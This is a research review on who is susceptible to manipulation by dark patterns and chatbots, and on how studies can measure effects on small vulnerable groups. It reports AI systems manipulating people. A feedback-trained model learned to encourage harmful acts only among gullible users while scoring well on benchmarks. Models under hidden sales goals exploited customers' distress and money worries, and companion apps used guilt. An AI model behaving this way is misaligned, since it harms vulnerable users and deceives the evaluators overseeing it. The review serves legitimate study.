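New York has since gone further to protect children. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reported in late October that the state was banning certain chatbot behaviours towards them. More laws may follow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year.

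### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC has used its general powers to examine chatbots. In 2025 it began investigating seven technology companies over potential harms to children and teenagers, as a California Senate press release noted. It also subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026, but CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) describes a broader concern with the risks of advanced models.

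The FTC has political reasons to be careful about special rules for children. In 1978 it proposed limits on television advertisements for sugary food during children's programmes, and Congress responded by cutting back its powers. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recalls this episode in an attack on a policy statement the FTC proposed in July 2026. Under the proposal, AI developers who steer a model's answers towards goals users don't expect would probably be advertising deceptively unless they clearly disclose it. The FTC assumes that consumers expect the most accurate answers possible because companies market chatbots as helpful.

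Techdirt objects that the proposal does not identify any deceived consumers. That is not unusual, because the FTC has long relied on its own reading of what consumers believe. Here the FTC considers the general public and does not treat children or people in crisis separately, although it could still apply its targeted-group rule to a company that aimed a chatbot at children.

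## How much do people differ in susceptibility to manipulation?

Experiments with manipulative websites and chatbots have found large effects on ordinary adults, but only weak and inconsistent differences between them and the groups that laws usually treat as vulnerable. Age is the best-supported predictor, but whether older or younger people are more susceptible depends on the technique. Studies disagree about the effect of education, and their estimates are too imprecise to resolve the disagreement. Temporary states such as being rushed could matter more than fixed traits, but the largest experiment on rushing people found that it made their decisions worse without making manipulation more effective.

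A trait is useful for defining a reference population only if it predicts how much manipulation changes people's decisions, not just what they decide. If pensioners buy more insurance than students from both a plain web page and a misleading one, they are not necessarily more susceptible to manipulation. Researchers therefore look for an interaction, which is a difference between groups in the size of the effect. Some well-known findings about who falls for manipulation are not interactions.

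### Education and income

Most of the evidence concerns dark patterns, website or app designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. The FTC's staff wrote in 2022 that these designs may harm people on lower incomes and other vulnerable groups more, while the EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from using them on anyone.

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, found that less educated people were more susceptible to mild and moderate dark patterns, which supports the idea of a vulnerable group. They told participants that they already had a subscription to an identity-theft protection service, free for six months and then billed monthly unless they opted out. Dark patterns of varying strength made it harder to opt out.

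Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, expected a similar result but did not find one. They asked UK adults recruited through Prolific to review the website of BeanStocks, an investment product that supposedly used an algorithm to trade. A pop-up then offered participants a chance to invest at least £10. The offer was either plain or used one of three dark patterns. Anyone who accepted went to a payment page, where they could choose an amount or cancel. The product did not exist, and the researchers explained this before anyone entered full card details. The main comparison covers 1,790 people.

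| Offer | Accepted | Chose an amount to invest | Change in the effect on acceptance per extra 10 years of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain offer | 49% | 8% | |
| "False hierarchy": the reject button is pale grey | 70% | 15% | +5 points |
| "Roach motel": two screens with no reject button | 61% | 10% | −4 points† |
| "Confirm shaming": to refuse, people must click "No, I don't care about securing my future" and so on | 55% | 11% | +5 points |

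† Significant only at the 10% level.

The three designs raised acceptance by about 14 percentage points on average, and neither income nor education significantly changed that effect. Zac and colleagues conclude that these traits may be of limited use for identifying susceptible people, and that all online consumers are potentially vulnerable.

The average effect is well established, but it could still differ greatly by education. The researchers graded education on six levels, from GCSEs (exams that British pupils take at 16) to a doctorate. They estimated that the effect of dark patterns grew by 0.1 points per level, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way. University graduates are three levels above people with only GCSEs, so the effect on graduates could be anywhere from 12 points weaker to 13 points stronger, when the average effect is only 14 points. The estimate for income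 is similarly imprecise.

So the two studies may not conflict, since an education gap like the one Luguri and Strahilevitz reported could fit within that margin. If they do conflict, their different designs could explain why. Luguri and Strahilevitz's participants had to act to avoid paying, whereas those in the BeanStocks experiment had to act to pay. Zac and colleagues also point out that participants in the earlier study barely responded to the price of the service, which suggests they may not have believed they would be billed.

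Two other studies that Zac and colleagues cite also disagree about education, but both relied on surveys that asked people to recognise dark patterns. Recognising a trick is different from resisting it, since a shopper may know that a countdown timer is fake and still hurry to buy.

Financial knowledge did not protect people from the investment offer either. In some of the analyses, people who scored higher on a four-question quiz about topics such as compound interest and inflation were slightly more affected by the time they reached the payment page. Zac and colleagues suggest that people interested in finance may have found the product more attractive. An evaluator using such a quiz to find susceptible volunteers might exclude the people this pitch worked on.

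### Why the effect of age depends on the technique

Older people were more susceptible to the grey button and the shaming message, by about 5 points per decade of age, with a margin of error of roughly 4. But they seemed less susceptible to the roach motel. Zac and colleagues suggest that this design relies on impatience, and the older people in their sample were more patient. When the researchers pooled the three designs, age made no significant difference.

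The evidence for these age differences was also weak. None of them was significant at the payment page, where people had to commit money. Susceptibility to the grey button and the shaming message also didn't rise steadily with age. The oldest fifth of participants seemed less affected than the next-oldest fifth, though the estimates for these smaller groups were very uncertain. At most, the evidence suggests that older people are slightly more susceptible to some designs, and it comes from one financial product in one country.

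An evaluator who tests a single technique on older adults could therefore find them more or less susceptible than average, depending on the technique. This complicates evaluations of chatbots, which can switch techniques within a conversation.

The payment page made a bigger difference than any trait. The grey button led to 22 extra acceptances per 100 people, but only 7 extra people per 100 went on to choose an amount. For the roach motel, the figures were 12 and 2. A second decision with no trick thus removed most of the absolute effect, although the grey button still nearly doubled the number of people who chose to invest. A person who would have cancelled at the payment page might buy from a site that already has their card details, so their susceptibility depends partly on the website.

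### Differences within groups

A real difference between age groups may still be a poor guide to individuals. On Zac and colleagues' estimates, the grey button would win over about 18 in every 100 people aged 30 and 33 in every 100 aged 60, assuming that it put nobody off. A regulator would have good reason to care about that gap, but labelling 60-year-olds as the susceptible group would be wrong for about 67 in every 100 of them and would overlook about 18 in every 100 30-year-olds.

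An evaluation that focused on older people could easily overlook most of those who are won over. In a crowd of 800 people aged 30 and 200 aged 60, about two thirds of those won over would be 30, even with the 60-year-olds about twice as likely to be won over. If the two groups were the same size, age would account for only about 3% of the variation in who was won over.

None of the 12 characteristics that Zac and colleagues recorded, including impulsiveness, trust, digital skills and attitudes to risk, significantly predicted who accepted the offer. Together with the dark patterns themselves, these characteristics explained less than 4% of the variation in acceptance. Single yes-or-no decisions are hard to predict, so the figure would be low even if some of the traits mattered.

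Zac and colleagues describe a large American survey of cognitive biases in which Stango and Zinman found a similar pattern. The median person showed 10 of the 17 biases tested, and demographic characteristics explained little of the difference between people. Biases varied more among the most educated people than between the most and least educated groups. A bias is only a weakness that a manipulator might exploit, but the survey makes it less likely that education or a similar label would identify the people at risk.

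These results weaken the case for using demographic groups as a stand-in for susceptible individuals, but not the case for protecting a group because its members have more to lose.

### People in a hurry

In the main experiment of the European Commission's 2022 behavioural study, researchers created a temporary vulnerability by rushing a randomly chosen half of the participants, rather than looking for people who were already vulnerable. *Testing for Manipulation*, by Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues, reports the experiment, which had 7,430 participants in Bulgaria, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden.

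Participants first imagined that they had an entertainment subscription and stated the monthly discount they would want for letting the provider share their data. They then chose between two packages. One protected their data, and the other shared it for a discount €2.50 smaller than they had asked for. Choosing the discounted package therefore contradicted their stated preference. It also cost them money, because a consistent choice earned ten times as many reward points.

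The rushed participants lost part of a bonus for every second they took, and they spent an average of 24 seconds on the choice. The others, who represented the law's average consumer, earned a bonus for explaining their choice in writing and spent an average of 144 seconds.

| Design of the cheaper offer | People who took their time | People in a hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 38% chose inconsistently | 45% chose inconsistently |
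| Data sharing hidden behind three dots | +12.3 points | +5.8 points |
| Message urging people not to waste time looking elsewhere | +6.0 points | +4.2 points† |
| The same message with a picture matched to their personality | +9.8 points | +5.5 points |

† Not statistically significant.

Hurrying added about 7 points to the rate of inconsistent choices even when the offer was plain. Because people were randomly assigned to hurry, other traits cannot explain this difference. The dark patterns seemed to add less to the rate for people in a hurry than for the others, but each effect has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the effects in the two columns may not differ.

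The rushed group may also have had less room to get worse. When the data sharing was hidden, both groups chose inconsistently about half the time, as they would have by choosing at random. Hurrying and hidden information could each have kept people from comparing the packages.

The rushed participants in this experiment made worse decisions, but the experiment showed no sign that they were more susceptible to manipulation. Zac and colleagues cite the Commission's study as finding that vulnerable consumers are more likely than average ones to make inconsistent choices when they face dark patterns. The totals show this, by 1 to 5 points, but the gap also appeared without a dark pattern.

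Bogliacino and colleagues' test comes closer to measuring manipulation than a count of purchases, because it counts choices that went against a preference the participant had stated a few minutes earlier. But the measure is noisy. Even with a plain offer and plenty of time, 38% chose inconsistently, so some people may have misunderstood the packages or never had a firm preference.

The researchers also checked three traits. Attitude to risk made no difference to the effect of dark patterns, which faded only among people with very low trust in others. The effect was stronger for patient people than for those who preferred immediate rewards, contrary to the stereotype of the impulsive victim. Bogliacino and colleagues warn that even their sample was too small to measure these differences reliably.

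A 30-second time limit is milder than what most people mean by a vulnerable state. Someone who is grieving, exhausted or afraid of losing their home may be in that state for months, and it may affect what they want as well as how carefully they compare offers. The experiment shows that researchers can separate the effect of a state from the effect of a manipulation, but they should not assume that its result applies to people who are in debt or bereaved.

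### Conversations with a manipulative chatbot

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested 233 adults in conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. About half took part in English and half in Chinese. Each participant read three short scenarios about an imaginary user, either on purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or on emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Every scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. In the purchase scenarios, for example, one harmful option resembled an online scam, with a tempting price, very few reviews and no actual product.

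Participants rated the options, discussed them with the chatbot for at least ten turns and rated them again. For some, the chatbot was neutral and tried to help. For others, it had a hidden goal of promoting one of the harmful options, and in one version it also had a list of manipulative tactics. Every version had the participant's scores on a short personality test.

| Share of decisions that shifted to a harmful option | Purchases | Emotional problems |
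|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 28% | 13% |
| Chatbot with a hidden goal | 61% | 42% |
| Chatbot with a hidden goal and a list of tactics | 60% | 42% |

The effect is very large, at around 30 points, though with so few participants the margin of error is at least 11 points either way. (The paper's abstract gives 36% for the neutral chatbot on purchases, but its results and detailed tables agree on 28%.)

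Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are more susceptible in financial decisions, possibly because they trust AI to be objective about numbers. But even with the neutral chatbot, people shifted to harmful choices more often for purchases than for emotional problems. Compared with that baseline, the manipulative chatbots increased harmful shifts by nearly the same amount in both cases, about 32 points for purchases and 29 for emotional problems. Comparing the raw rates therefore has the same problem as Akbulut and colleagues' comparison of countries.

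The researchers then looked for traits that predicted harmful shifts. They scored each decision as −1 if it got worse, 1 if it improved and 0 if neither happened, and estimated how the score varied with age, sex, education, personality and other factors. Their tables contain 54 such estimates for factors other than the type of chatbot. Two are significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce two or three.

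One of the two was self-esteem. In the purchase scenarios, people with lower self-esteem made more harmful shifts. A 10-point difference on the questionnaire went with a change of about 0.2 in the score, compared with 0.59 for talking to the chatbot with a hidden goal. Age, sex, education and the five standard personality traits were not significant predictors in either kind of decision. Neither was social support, the study's closest measure of loneliness. Greater trust in AI went with worse purchases, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.09).

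The other significant result came from a scale designed to predict who falls for social engineering, the deceptions that criminals use to get passwords or money, as in phishing emails. Sabour and colleagues used it to measure six traits, including obedience and a readiness to trust. Only a sense of obligation to others mattered, and only for emotional problems. People with a strong sense of obligation made better decisions, although the scale counts this trait as a weakness. A questionnaire that identifies likely victims of phishing may therefore be little use for predicting who will follow a chatbot's bad advice.

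The paper also reports that unemployed people tended to make worse purchases, but this result too was not significant at the usual level. The label "unemployed" is doubtful, because the category is "other" in the tables, meaning neither full-time nor part-time work, and could include students and retired people. Only 14 people in the purchase scenarios belonged to it.

Sabour and colleagues did not test for interactions between personal traits and chatbot type, so their estimates show who made worse decisions across all the chatbots, including the neutral one. Even a reliable predictor in this analysis would not have identified people susceptible to manipulation. Someone with low self-esteem, for example, might drop a good choice after talking to any adviser, honest or not.

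The lack of clear predictors is also only weak evidence that traits don't matter. The participants' average age was about 31, and the researchers excluded anyone with a current mental or physical illness to protect them. A sample of healthy young adults can't show how the same chatbot would affect people of 80 or people with depression. The chatbot also had access to personality scores, so it may have evened out some differences by finding a suitable approach for each type of person.

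### Do the same people fall for it twice?

The clearest predictor in the AI experiments is initial disagreement, though this evidence concerns persuasion in general. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study of political conversations, people who disagreed with the chatbot at the start moved further than average. But disagreement depends on the topic and is not a fixed trait. A voter might disagree with the chatbot on housing and agree with it on immigration, and would then be in the more persuadable group only when the subject was housing.

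The same doubt applies to manipulation. If a trick works on 33 people out of 100, those 33 may nearly always fall for it while the other 67 never do, or everyone may have a one-in-three chance of falling for it on a given day. A susceptible group exists only in the first case. In the second, a developer would have to protect everyone. A study that exposes each person to the trick once, as Zac and colleagues' experiment did, gets the same result in both cases.

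Few studies test the same people repeatedly, and those that do suggest that susceptibility can change quickly. In a smaller laboratory experiment, Bogliacino and colleagues had people choose between pairs of lotteries over many rounds. Participants became more consistent with practice, but they learned less when an emotional message promoted one of the lotteries. In Sabour and colleagues' emotional scenarios, by contrast, participants seemed to make more harmful shifts as they went on (p = 0.06), perhaps because they grew less wary of the chatbot's advice. Neither experiment retested people on another day, so neither can show whether the most susceptible participants in one test would also be the most susceptible in the next.

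## Can an AI system single out its most susceptible users?

In simulations, a chatbot trained on users' approval learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% of users who rewarded it, while treating everyone else well. Many current models use a customer's distress or money worries as a sales argument when a business gives them a hidden goal. Neither result shows that chatbots in ordinary use seek out the people they can influence most. Data from real conversations show that many people in distress use chatbots and that a small share of conversations go badly, but rarely show whether the chatbot caused the harm.

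An average can hide this kind of targeting. Suppose 100 people each have 50 conversations with a chatbot, and 2% of all the conversations are manipulative. If the chatbot spreads the manipulative ones evenly, each person has one. If it concentrates them on two people, all 50 of each one's conversations are manipulative, and the other 98 people have none. The average is 2% either way, but in the second case an evaluator who recruited only from the 98 would find no manipulation.

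Researchers have struggled to find traits that predict who is susceptible, but a chatbot may not need a list of such traits in advance. Training can make it respond to any cue that correlates with successful persuasion, including cues that no questionnaire records.

### A chatbot that learned whom to encourage

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already undergone safety training. Other language models played its users and rated its replies thumbs up or thumbs down. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model to write more replies like the approved ones and fewer like the rejected ones, repeating this until the ratings stopped improving.

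In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. When all of them approved of encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage them, and it also offered advice on how to go ahead.

The researchers then gave most of the users the profiles of independent people and had them reward sound advice. The rest, whose profiles suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, still rewarded encouragement. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage them and to behave appropriately with everyone else. It also gave opposite kinds of reply to two users who differed only in these traits.

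The ratings explain why. Among 100 such users, giving everyone sound advice pleases 98 and encouraging everyone pleases the other two, so a model can please all 100 only if it tells the two groups apart.

On standard benchmarks for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), the model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as it had before training. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when they made up three quarters of the data, but it improved the benchmark scores. An evaluator who relied on those scores would have thought the problem was shrinking.

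The experiment shows what this kind of training can do, but it doesn't establish how any company's chatbot behaves. The users were simulated, and their profiles contained clear hints about their character, although targeting also emerged when the profiles did not call them gullible. Each conversation was a single exchange, so the model could not probe for weaknesses. Because the targeted users already wanted to do the harmful thing, the model learned whom it could safely encourage, which is slightly different from learning whose mind it could change.

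### Do real users reward harmful replies?

The simulation depends on some users approving of replies that harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. Another model flagged conversations with "disempowerment potential", which could distort a user's beliefs or in which the user was handing moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average.

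Conversations in which users regretted something they had done on Claude's advice, such as sending a message it had drafted, scored well below average in user ratings. But conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief scored above average, presumably because the users still held it. User ratings can therefore steer a model away from mistakes that people recognise and towards those they don't.

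But developers do not have to train on raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which predict which replies people will prefer and are used to help train chatbots. They used it to choose among up to 32 candidate replies to prompts designed to provoke disempowering answers. This did not change the share of disempowering replies much, so at least on those prompts, the training signal did not strongly reward the behaviour or discourage it.

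### Assistants with a hidden sales goal

A business that deploys a chatbot can also tell it what to promote. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how 15 models pursue such a goal when a customer mentions a vulnerability. They first asked each model 20 times to choose between two options, without giving it a goal, and then told it to promote the option it had not favoured.

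In one case, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The assistant recommended the refund every time when it had no goal. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

In each message, a customer disclosed distress, money worries, lack of knowledge or having nobody to talk to. In a matching message, the customer said the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." Two other language models judged whether each reply used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to accept the promoted option.

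Jiang and colleagues measured targeting as an interaction by comparing how much the hidden goal raised the share of such replies for the two kinds of customer. If the share rose by 18 percentage points for customers who were short of money and by 8 points for those who weren't, the targeting effect would be 10 points.

Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the hidden goal, and 12 of them targeted distress or money worries. Across the nine open-source models, the targeting effect was 6.7 points for distress and 10.4 for money worries. For the newest Gemini model in the study, the figures were 19.4 and 21.6. Having nobody to talk to made no difference to the targeting. The open-source models were more likely to use a customer's expertise as a selling point than a customer's lack of knowledge.

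More advanced models do not necessarily target susceptible users more. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the assigned goal in at most 2.1% of its replies. GPT-5.4-mini did so in 31.3% when the instruction was overt, but it exploited customers' money worries less often than their financial comfort. In one reply, it advised a customer who was short of money not to buy the seat selection it was supposed to sell.

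These results measure only the models' propensity to manipulate, because no real customer read the replies. The models also did not have to discover the customer's weakness, because the customer stated it. It remains unknown whether distressed customers would have given in more often than calm ones, and the experiments on human traits give little reason to assume so.

Targeting was also hard to detect from the transcripts. When Jiang and colleagues asked standard language models to distinguish exploitative from ordinary sales talk, the best were right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors trained for the task reached 83% when given the customer's message, but they missed more of the exploitative replies to vulnerable customers than to others. The researchers suggest that comforting and manipulative sentences share most of their words. Automated graders may therefore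 be least reliable for vulnerable customers, whom evaluators most want to protect.

### Does personalisation make AI more persuasive?

Adapting to each user makes a system more dangerous only if a tailored message works better than a good general one, and the evidence on this conflicts.

Matz and colleagues reported in 2024 that personalised messages written by language models outperformed generic ones. Salvi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 debate people, sometimes with demographic information about its opponent. Their best-known figure, an 81.2% increase in the odds of persuasion, compares GPT-4 using this information with human debaters who had none. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the figure as evidence that personalisation is decisive, but the figure combines the effect of the information with any advantage of the AI. Personalisation probably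 accounts for much of the increase, since GPT-4 without the information was only about as persuasive as the humans.

Large political studies found much smaller effects from personalisation. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that messages tailored to a reader's characteristics were little more persuasive than generic ones. In the 77,000-person study by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), personalisation increased persuasion by less than one point on a 100-point scale.

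Newer results are no more consistent. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two experiments on appeals for donations. Personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in the second experiment but not in the first. Messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both, so a system that misjudges its user may lose influence. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long trial of AI companionship in which access to a user's earlier chats did not make the AI more engaging, likeable or helpful.

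Part of the disagreement comes from what the studies compare. Tailoring can improve more on a weak generic message than on a strong one, and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that the large studies with small gains used strong generic prompts. Some studies also asked people how persuasive a message seemed, which may not match how much it persuaded them. A chatbot without a profile still adapts to what its user writes, so an experiment that adds a profile measures only the profile's added benefit.

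Hackenburg and colleagues found only a small average gain from personalisation, which is good evidence that it does not transform political persuasion for most people. It could still have a large effect on a few, since a gain of 40 points for 1% of users would raise the average by only 0.4 points.

### Worse answers for some users

A model can treat people differently without trying to influence them. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan et al., AAAI 2026) tested three models on the same factual questions, paired with short descriptions of the person asking. The models tended to answer less accurately or refuse more often when the description suggested that the user had weaker English, had less education or came from outside the United States.

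Giving some users more wrong answers and refusals is unequal quality rather than manipulation. A wrong answer about chemistry does not push the user towards any particular decision, and a refusal leaves the user's beliefs unchanged. To show manipulation, the researchers would have needed to find that the errors served some goal, for example that less educated users were told more often to buy something.

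Unequal quality can still do damage, because the users who receive worse answers may also be less able to check them. The result also matters for manipulation because it shows that models change their behaviour in response to signs of who is asking, even without instructions to do so. Kempermann and colleagues found that the same answer was less safe for vulnerable people, whereas Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that the answer to the same question changed depending on who seemed to be asking.

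### How many people in distress use chatbots?

OpenAI, the company with the most users, estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) what share of users show signs of a mental health emergency or heavy emotional reliance in a given week. The last column of the table applies those rates to ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, a figure from The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

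| Possible sign, October 2025 | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%† | 1.2 million |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

† Also includes messages with implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. OpenAI also warns that its estimates could change significantly as its methods improve. When a condition is this rare, a classifier that wrongly flags one healthy user in a thousand can flag more healthy users than affected ones.

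Emotional reliance looks one-fifth as common when OpenAI counts messages instead of users. A developer that reported only the share of messages would therefore make the affected group look smaller without publishing anything false.

These figures show how many people in distress use ChatGPT, not how many it harms. Some people in any large population will be suicidal or psychotic in a given week, and a chatbot that helped every one of them would produce the same count, or perhaps a higher one, since people would have more reason to use it. The figures on reliance come closer to measuring an effect of the product, because nobody can rely on ChatGPT without using it, but a person who was already isolated may rely on whatever is available.

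The rates show that there are enough vulnerable users to matter, and that these users tell the chatbot about their condition. A developer that has published such figures would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen them.

### When conversations go wrong

Sharma and colleagues come closer to measuring harm. Besides the rated conversations, they analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In about one in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. In 0.076% (about 1,100 conversations), Claude seriously risked distorting the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. Milder problems were more common, and their frequency varied by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software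 development.

The AI mostly agreed with users. They described a suspicion, such as that relatives or the government were watching them, and asked whether they were right. The AI emphatically confirmed it, and they came back with a larger suspicion. An evaluation that counted only changed minds would miss this, because these users ended up on the side they started on. Akbulut and colleagues' measure of strengthened beliefs might catch it.

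Both disempowerment potential and signs that it had led to actual harm became more common as the user's vulnerability increased. This is consistent with chatbots affecting vulnerable people more, but does not prove that they do. Part of the association may be built into the definitions, since an AI can only confirm a delusion if the user already has one. The same model also rated the user's vulnerability and the AI's behaviour from a single transcript, so a disturbing conversation could have raised both ratings.

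In around 700 conversations (0.048%), users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Some then ended relationships or confronted the people they suspected. Sharma and colleagues regard this figure as a likely lower bound, because many people never return to report what they did. But we can't tell from the transcripts what these users would have believed without Claude. Someone convinced of a conspiracy might have found the same confirmation on a forum, or might have let the idea go.

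Courts may have to answer that question for individual users. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* reports that a court has brought together several mental health cases involving ChatGPT in a single California proceeding.

### Does heavy use make people lonelier?

The people who use chatbots most differ from other users. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analysed over 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. They recommend studying specific groups of users as well as the platform as a whole.

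*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week study of 981 adults who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, but the heaviest user averaged almost 28. Those who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, saw other people less and depended more on it.

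This does not show that the extra time made them lonely, because participants chose how long to talk. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned only the type of chatbot and the kind of conversation. They adjusted for how lonely participants were at the start, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that people who were already lonelier talked more. But a participant whose relationship ended in the second week might have felt lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one at all made people more or less lonely.

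Other trials did compare chatbots with alternatives and found little sign that ordinary use makes people lonelier. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted another student each day, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. It fell by about 2% among those who messaged a supportive chatbot, the same as among those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Stanford Social Innovation Review reports a larger benefit in work by De Freitas and colleagues, who found that brief chats with an AI companion eased loneliness about as well as talking to a person. Both findings can be true if a chat relieves loneliness for an hour but the relief does not build up over weeks.

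None of these comparisons varies the chatbot's behaviour, so none can test whether that behaviour draws people in. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit in which five of six companion apps responded to a user's goodbye with emotional manipulation, such as guilt. These tactics made people from the general population stay longer. The article also cites a 21-day trial in which word games proved more habit-forming than an AI companion, so companionship alone may not be what keeps people coming back.

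Kirk and colleagues varied the behaviour over a longer period. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make it warmer and more personal, or colder and more formal, and randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five versions. Participants talked to it every weekday for four weeks. The warmer versions were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet people who used them felt 10 points more understood, on average over the month, and 6 points sadder when conversations ended. Four weeks of conversations brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

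The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the difference in attachment must come from the chatbot and not from the kind of person who seeks one out. Attachment was strongest with moderately warm versions, and the typical model released in 2025 was already somewhat warm on the same scale. The effect is an average over a cross-section of British adults, so a few of them may account for much of it.

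## How can a study measure effects on a small susceptible group?

A study can measure an AI system's average effect on a small group if researchers can define the group and recruit enough of its members, often several hundred per condition. It can't measure the effect on any one person, so it can't identify the most susceptible individuals. Researchers can instead search for the most affected group above a chosen size, but they will find only groups they can distinguish using the recorded data.

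### Individual, average and subgroup effects

Suppose that an outcome Y is 1 if someone changes their mind and 0 if they don't. Each person i has two potential outcomes: Yᵢ(1), what they would do after talking to the AI, and Yᵢ(0), what they would do in the control condition. These define three effects:

- The individual effect is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0). It is 1 if the person would change their mind only with the AI, −1 if they would do so only in the control condition, and 0 if the condition makes no difference.
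- The average effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E stands for the mean over the whole population.
- The subgroup effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0) | G = g], the same mean within one group g.

*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) also describes the conditional average effect, τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]. This is the average effect among people who share the same recorded traits x, for example 80-year-old women who live alone. The recorded traits allow no finer distinction, but two women in that group may still respond differently.

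Random assignment lets a study measure average effects, because the control group shows what the other participants would have done on average without the AI, though not what any particular participant would have done.

### From 10% to 30%

If 30% of people change their minds with the AI and 20% do so without it, the average effect is 10 percentage points. The share of people the AI moved towards its position could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, because some people might have changed their minds only without it. Both mixtures in this table would produce the same data.

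| When people would change their minds | If the AI changed as few as possible | If the AI changed as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| In either condition | 20% | 0% |
| Only with the AI | 10% | 30% |
| Only in the control condition | 0% | 20% |
| In neither | 70% | 50% |

Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that limits of this kind are the tightest possible without further information, so a larger sample would not narrow them. A regulator who set a 15% cap on the share of people the AI changed could not tell whether this model exceeded the cap.

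Recorded traits can narrow the range. Suppose that a quarter of participants said beforehand that they were open to changing their view. Of these, 75% changed their minds with the AI and 65% without it, compared with 15% and 5% of everyone else. The overall rates are still 30% and 20%. But only 35% of the open-minded group kept their view without the AI, so the AI can't have made the difference for more than 35% of them. For everyone else the maximum is 15%, because only 15% changed their minds with the AI. The overall maximum therefore falls from 30% to 20%.

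The range shrinks to exactly 10% if everyone who would have changed their mind in the control condition would also have done so with the AI. Jun and Lee (2018) make this assumption in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*. They divide the average effect by the share of people who would not have changed their minds in the control condition, and call the result the "persuasion rate". In this example, it is 10% divided by 80%, or 12.5%.

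The assumption does not always hold for chatbots. In Akbulut and colleagues' health experiments, the information cards sometimes worked better than the model, so the cards must have suited some participants better. In the policy experiments, people's beliefs tended to change less when the model appealed to fear or guilt. The appeals may have put people off, or the model may have used them when people were already resisting.

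### Why the biggest changers look too susceptible

If an evaluator identifies susceptible people by picking those whose views moved furthest after talking to the AI, the result will exaggerate their susceptibility, because people's answers also vary for other reasons. Suppose the AI moves everyone by exactly 5 points on a 100-point scale, and answers also drift at random between the first and second ratings, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The 10% who moved furthest would show an average shift of about 23 points, although they are no more susceptible than anyone else. If the evaluator tested them again on a similar topic, their average shift would fall to about 5 points.

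*Response heterogeneity* (Norbury and Seymour, 2018) describes the same mistake in psychiatry. Researchers label patients as "responders" if they improve during treatment, then train software to predict who will respond. But some of those patients would have improved anyway, and unless researchers compare them with the control group, the software may learn to predict natural recovery.

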